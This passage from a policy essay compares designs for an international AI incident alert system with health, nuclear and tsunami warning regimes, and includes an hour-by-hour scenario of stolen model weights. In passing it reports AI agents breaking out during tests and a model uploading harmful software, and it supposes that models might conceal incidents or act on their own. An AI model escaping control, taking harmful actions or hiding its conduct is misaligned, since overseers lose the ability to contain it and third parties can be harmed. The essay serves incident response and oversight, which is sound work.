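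Whistleblowers can reveal what no outsider would think to ask about. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. If a company overlooks such signs, an employee who recognises them may be the only person able to warn others. But an employee may know only part of the story or bear a grudge, so their report is a reason to request records, much as a rumour in a local newspaper is a reason for WHO to ask questions.

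Journalists belong on the list too, since both Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after press reports. Some cases need several sources. Intelligence agencies, reporters and media researchers revealed the Russian influence campaigns in Gomez and colleagues' test. Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI developers would not have found the pattern even if they had all pooled their data.

### What is different about AI?

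Pandemics, tsunamis and nuclear accidents eventually produce physical signals that outsiders can detect. Seismic waves cross the planet, infected travellers board aircraft, and the ruthenium released in 2017 drifted over Europe, where its isotopes gave clues to its origin. By contrast, developers, and sometimes their suppliers, hold nearly all the early evidence of an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues add that developers also have the least to gain from reporting it, which is their main argument for mandatory reporting.

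Theft is also harder to notice. An inspector can see that a radioactive source is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and working. Only access records or unusual network traffic will reveal the theft, and a competent intruder will try to alter or avoid both. The thief can then make more copies, so recovering one does not remove the rest. A virus also multiplies, but laboratories can sequence it and trace its relatives. A stolen model offered through a website is harder to identify, because users see only its answers, which its new owner can change.

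Unlike earthquakes and viruses, human attackers try to avoid detection, and a future model might too. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but that is little evidence about whether other incidents were successfully concealed.

Secrecy also makes incidents harder to check. The full record of a break-in may identify the victim, reveal how to repeat the attack and contain the developer's trade secrets. Anthropic published a lightly redacted record of one incident, but said in July that it could not yet release others because it had to protect the organisations affected. A foreign government that receives a warning may therefore have to accept it without being able to check the crucial evidence. Irregular argues that companies should agree in advance on how to share such records, because lawyers will otherwise have to negotiate the terms during an emergency.

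AI incidents are easier to check in one respect, because investigators can rerun parts of them, which is impossible with an accident like Chernobyl. Anthropic restarted its models from particular points in the record, changed what they saw and watched what they did next. It found that clearer hints that the internet was real barely changed the behaviour of the model that had uploaded the harmful software, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An outside investigator with the same records and the same model could repeat the experiment. That would be stronger verification than WHO or the IAEA can get from a government's written answers.

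### When a warning helps the attacker

Attackers read warnings about AI incidents, and those with capable AI models may be able to act on them within hours, whereas a tsunami warning has no effect on the tsunami.

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in software that runs millions of websites, and word leaks before anyone has written a fix. Attackers now know where to look, and a skilled one with a good AI model may be able to work out the missing details from a vague warning. Until there is a fix, website owners can only respond to that warning by shutting their sites down.

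Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in July. It contacted the three victims three days before it told the public, and it withheld their names. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published, and naming that victim might have let an attacker exploit its weaknesses.

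## Which features would an AI alert system need?

Most of the parts an AI alert system needs already exist in at least one of the older systems. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such parts for AI. They disagree most about how many countries should take part and whether reporting should be a legal duty.

### Four proposals

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want a channel between only the United States and China. These two countries lead in frontier AI, and two governments have fewer competing aims to reconcile than a larger group would. Neither side would have enforceable duties. Officials would exchange technical facts about sudden events that endanger lives or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would have three tiers that determine when and how officials use it. Karson and Koh draw on a distinction by the Frontier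 Model Forum, an industry group, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

The channel would exclude attacks that one government has clearly made on the other, and neither side could use it to assign blame. These rules make sense diplomatically, but in the first hours of a break-in, nobody may know whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a model acting on its own. The rules can work only if officials send the technical facts before they know which it is.

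Two related proposals put more weight on regular meetings. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing dialogue in which the two countries agree on definitions before incidents occur and review incidents together afterwards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining over concessions.

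Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a wider network made up of China and the AI safety institutes of seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and India. Members would have a binding duty to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. The article's main evidence is the wave of sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of X, while Grok's developer, xAI, blocked the images only where they were illegal. These governments reacted within days without needing an alert, so the episode is better evidence for a joint response than for a faster warning. The article also suggests that every member commit to a minimum response, which would matter more than the data-sharing deadline in a case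 like Grok's.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a national system for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then find someone using it to prepare an attack on an electricity substation. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, examine the model and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

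This gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges the problem and suggests that the agency review each document before release. More seriously, the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it could have missed the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests.

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty body that can check what countries tell it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. Outside monitored data centres, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the monitored chips, and technicians could rerun declared computing jobs to check that the declarations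 were true. These controls are meant to enforce a ban rather than send warnings, but they would also make it harder for a thief to run a stolen model for many users.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. They also expect that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site until the technology improves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements and notes that a single source can list up to a hundred measures for checking compliance. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet reliable enough for governments to use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the IAEA's authority depends on physical evidence. Its inspectors can count centrifuges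 and detect traces of nuclear material, and an "IAEA for AI" would need some equivalent.

An alert system doesn't have to wait for that equivalent, because a government can take precautions based on a warning it can't fully verify.

### What should trigger a report?

Some events should require a report before anyone is hurt. A short list could include the suspected theft of a frontier model's weights, a developer's loss of control of a model, and a model helping someone develop a weapon that could kill many people. The IHR's list of diseases works this way, as do the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested. American nuclear rules go further. Ortega cites a utility that told the regulator in 2024 that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in if the core melts, had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core would melt. California's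 SB 53, by contrast, requires a report of a stolen model only after it has hurt somebody.

Early triggers could give officials too many trivial reports, especially if the wording is broad. Ortega imagines a developer who realises that someone will use its model to overload a water treatment plant's computers. The staff on duty may not know enough about water plants to judge whether serious harm could "plausibly" follow, which is the OECD's test for a hazard. A short list spares them that judgment. Waiting for harm doesn't guarantee fewer reports. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated memo, would have the two governments report any AI incident that costs more than $200,000, and an ordinary software failure at a large company could easily cost that much.

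The first message should be short enough to send within an hour. It should state what happened and when, which model was involved, whether the danger is contained, what the sender doesn't know and when the next update will come. The precedent is the Early Notification Convention, which has no assessment period that a government could prolong to delay notification.

An alert sent quickly may be wrong, and people may act on it before they see the correction. An AI alert could therefore report "suspected theft, extent unknown" and give figures later, as Japan's tsunami warnings now do when the first estimate looks unreliable.

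### Who answers, and do they practise?

Each member of an AI alert system needs an office that can receive a message at any hour, with staff who know whom to contact. During the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the scientists in Hawaii had few such contacts. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people on 35-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays. That is a large expense for a small country when an alert may never come.

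A country could instead give the job to its national cyber response team. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, already checks whether this team belongs to an international emergency network. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, which runs the US side of the nuclear notification link with Russia. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration in the same way. Each country would need both agencies, because a diplomat may not understand a fault report and an engineer may lack the authority to act on one.

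Members should also test the line, because test messages at the IAEA have gone unconfirmed. They could send one another a blank message every month, without notice, and rehearse a full incident every year or two. The blank messages would reveal only whether someone is there to answer. Rival governments may worry that a rehearsal will reveal how they would respond to a real attack, but rehearsing a fictional failure at a fictional company need not reveal much.

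### Rumours, insiders and evidence

A central body should accept reports from victims, cloud providers, researchers and journalists, as WHO does for outbreaks. Otherwise it will not learn of incidents that developers miss or hide. Aviation shows how much extra sources can add. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%.

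A body that accepts reports from anyone will receive false ones, and a company could submit one to hurt a rival. The body should therefore question the developer and its government before telling anyone else. The International Health Regulations give a country 24 hours to answer such questions, which is too long for a fast attack. China already gives most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident, so a developer could probably answer briefly in the same time.

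Employees need a way to report incidents without going through their employer, who could dismiss them for speaking up. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked the US Commerce Department to give AI company staff and third parties a similar way to report.

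Companies may object that a resentful employee could use such a route to give away trade secrets. The law can limit that risk by protecting only reports to a named authority. The protection should cover only the person who reports, so that a company that caused an incident still faces its penalty when one of its engineers reports it.

Recipients will want proof that an alert is accurate. Without it, a government could deny a real incident, or invent one to make a competitor's customers switch off a useful system. Developers will resist opening their records to a foreign government, partly for good reasons. They could instead agree in advance on an outside evaluator who would read the records in confidence and tell other governments whether the records support the developer's account. The first warning should go out before this check begins.

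### What to send, and to whom

An AI alert system should have several levels. With a single alarm, officials would have to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing, the choice that divided WHO's COVID-19 committee in January 2020. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites INES, the nuclear event scale, as a precedent for grading AI risks. But INES rates severity, which nobody will know on the first day of a theft, just as nobody knew it on the first day of the Fukushima accident.

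An AI alert system would do better to grade alerts by what recipients should do, for example "for information", "check your systems" and "act now". A sender can judge this much sooner than the final toll. Officials might still choose the middle level out of caution, so each level should commit members to particular steps, and the sender should be free to start at the highest level.

Urgent alerts and later reports need separate channels. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, similarly separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, few systems both teach lessons and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their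 mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably under NIST. Such a hub would suit reports meant for learning.

If there are two channels, an official in a hurry may pick the wrong one. An AI alert system could have one office that receives and sorts everything, much as the IAEA has a single emergency website. It could also use the same reference number for an alert and the full report that follows months later.

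Because attackers read warnings too, an alert should have two parts. The public part lists protective steps, such as disconnecting a service. The restricted part describes how the attack works and goes only to named contact points, over an encrypted system like the IAEA's. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center similarly shares its detailed maps only with national offices.

A hospital may decide not to disconnect a system if the sender withholds the reason. The sender can reduce this risk by setting a date for releasing the details, normally once a fix is ready.

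### A stolen model, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder steals the weights of a frontier model from a company in country A. The events in this table happen regardless of the rules.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder copies the weights. The company's software flags an unusual transfer, but nobody looks at the alarm overnight |
| 6 | Security staff read the alarm and tell A's government that they suspect a theft |
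| 20 | A copy starts running on rented servers in country B |
| 30 | The company confirms the theft |
| 40 | The firm that owns the servers in B finds the files and tells B's government |
| 60 | A second copy starts running in country C |
| 70 | Someone uses the second copy to shut down a hospital's computers in C |

Under rules modelled on the International Health Regulations (IHR), a central body takes WHO's place, and countries must always report theft of model weights. This example assumes that every government uses all the time it is allowed. Country A has 24 hours from the confirmation at hour 30, so it notifies the central body at hour 54. Country B is treated like a country with an imported case, so it has 24 hours from its discovery at hour 40 and must report by hour 64.

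The central body must keep A's report confidential unless the danger has spread or A probably can't control it. A bold director would conclude at hour 54 that nobody can contain a copied file, and would warn C six hours before the second copy starts running. A cautious director would wait for B's report at hour 64, when the copy in C has been running for four hours and the hospital has six hours left to prepare. If theft were not on the list, A could take 48 hours to assess the suspicion and another 24 to report it, so its report would arrive at hour 78, after the attack on the hospital.

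Under rules modelled on the Early Notification Convention, A must send word at once if the theft is likely to matter abroad, even without confirmation. If its officials take an hour to write a short message, it goes out at hour 7. They can't know which countries are in danger, so the central body forwards the message to everyone. B then has 13 hours before the first copy runs there, and C has 53.

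But A also judges whether the theft matters to other countries. It might wait for confirmation at hour 30, or decide there is nothing to report. The convention puts the duty to report on the country where the accident happened, so B would not clearly have to pass on what it learned at hour 40. If neither country reported the theft, C's government would first hear of it at hour 70, from its own hospital.

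Under rules modelled on the tsunami system, developers would agree in advance to send their security alarms automatically to a shared centre. Its staff would see an alarm as soon as it went off, even if nobody at the company was looking, and send out an unconfirmed warning an hour later. They would describe the danger and let each government decide what to do.

No network currently sends AI developers' alarms about suspicious transfers to a shared centre, and few companies would let outsiders monitor those alarms. Most of the alarms would also be false. If ten developers each flagged two suspicious transfers a week, the centre would receive 1,040 alarms a year, and perhaps none of them would be a theft.

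| Model for the rules | When B's government learns | When C's government learns | Warning before the copy runs in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | Hour 40, from the server firm | Hour 54 to 64 | Six hours at best, none at worst |
| Early Notification Convention | Hour 7 at best, hour 40 at worst | Hour 7 at best, hour 70 at worst | 53 hours at best, none at worst |
| Tsunami system | Hour 1 | Hour 1 | 59 hours |

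Even an early warning might not protect the hospital. B and C could ask firms that rent out chips to check their large new customers. They could also search for the stolen files by their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing one number in a file changes the code, so this would find only unaltered copies. They might help most by telling hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses and watch for intruders.

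The best set of rules would borrow from all three. Theft would be on a list of events that must be reported, as under the IHR, and A would have to report a suspicion at once, as under the convention. Any country that found a copy would also have to report it at once, rather than within the 24 hours the IHR allows. C would then hear at about hour 7. If A kept quiet, C would hear from B at about hour 41 and still have 19 hours before the second copy runs. The company would also have a night shift, as in the tsunami system, which could save another six hours.

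### Two countries or many?

If A were the United States, and B and C were Brazil and Kenya, a warning sent through a channel between Washington and Beijing would not reach Brazil or Kenya. A thief can rent servers almost anywhere, so no one can know in advance which countries will need the warning.

Many countries would have little to send in return. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, some of them only recommendations, and confirmed that such provisions were absent in 78 cases. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on the governance of general-purpose AI, but only two each on incident reporting. A lack of reporting rules is a poor reason to exclude a country, because a government can receive a warning without a reporting law of its own.

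A large network also needs a central office that passes messages on, as the IAEA does. If every pair of members made its own agreement instead, Just Security's eight members would need 28 agreements (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and fifty countries would need 1,225. With a central office, fifty countries need only fifty links.

The two designs can work together. The United States and China could keep their private line and each promise to tell a central office when a danger they discuss on it could reach other countries. The promise might make them less frank with each other. To limit this, the government of the country where the incident began could write the wider warning itself and leave out whatever the recipients don't need. Karson and Koh would start with two countries but leave room for others to join.

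### Voluntary or binding?

Reporting rules should differ for companies and governments. Companies need a legal duty to report incidents, which courts can enforce with fines. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

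A legal duty has less effect on governments, because nobody can fine them. The IHR bound China in 2019, but China still withheld information. A voluntary channel can also open much sooner than a treaty takes effect. But under a purely voluntary scheme, country A in the example could stay silent without breaking a promise. A public commitment that names offices and sets a deadline would at least make its silence embarrassing.

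Even that may be hard to get between Washington and Beijing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The United States therefore looks unlikely to soon accept a binding duty to warn other countries.

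Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention just after Chernobyl had shown them the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar point about the IAEA: the bombing of Hiroshima produced a shared view of the nuclear threat, and AI has no equivalent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for the United Nations to convene an international AI agency by 2028. The proposal's supporters would first have to settle what the agency would verify, what would prompt a closer inspection and how members would respond to a violation. An alert system could begin before they answer these questions, and its record of real incidents might help them.

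### What can start now?

| Feature | Possible now | Needs new law or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers before harm | An agreed list of events | Laws that require reports of theft even when nobody is hurt |
| Short first message | A shared form | A legal duty on national authorities to pass warnings abroad |
| Contact points at all hours | Named offices, or extra duties for cyber response teams | Nothing further |
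| Unofficial reports | A public address for tips, and staff to check them | A legal power to demand quick answers from companies |
| Verification | Outside evaluators, with the developer's consent | Access without consent, and reliable monitoring of chips |
| Protection for those who report | Company policies | Laws against retaliation in every member country |
| Graded alerts | An agreed scale | Laws only where a level releases money or emergency powers |
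| Separate channels | Singapore's proposed pilot for learning, beside a line for alerts | Limits on using learning reports to punish people |
| Secure handling of details | Encrypted messages between named offices | Confidentiality agreements, as the EU requires before sharing secrets abroad |
| Exercises | Blank messages and rehearsals of fictional incidents | Nothing further |

The first steps cost little, but they need officials with the time and authority to take them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, an endorsement from two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process". That risk is already visible in public statements, which in mid-November still did not explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are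 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
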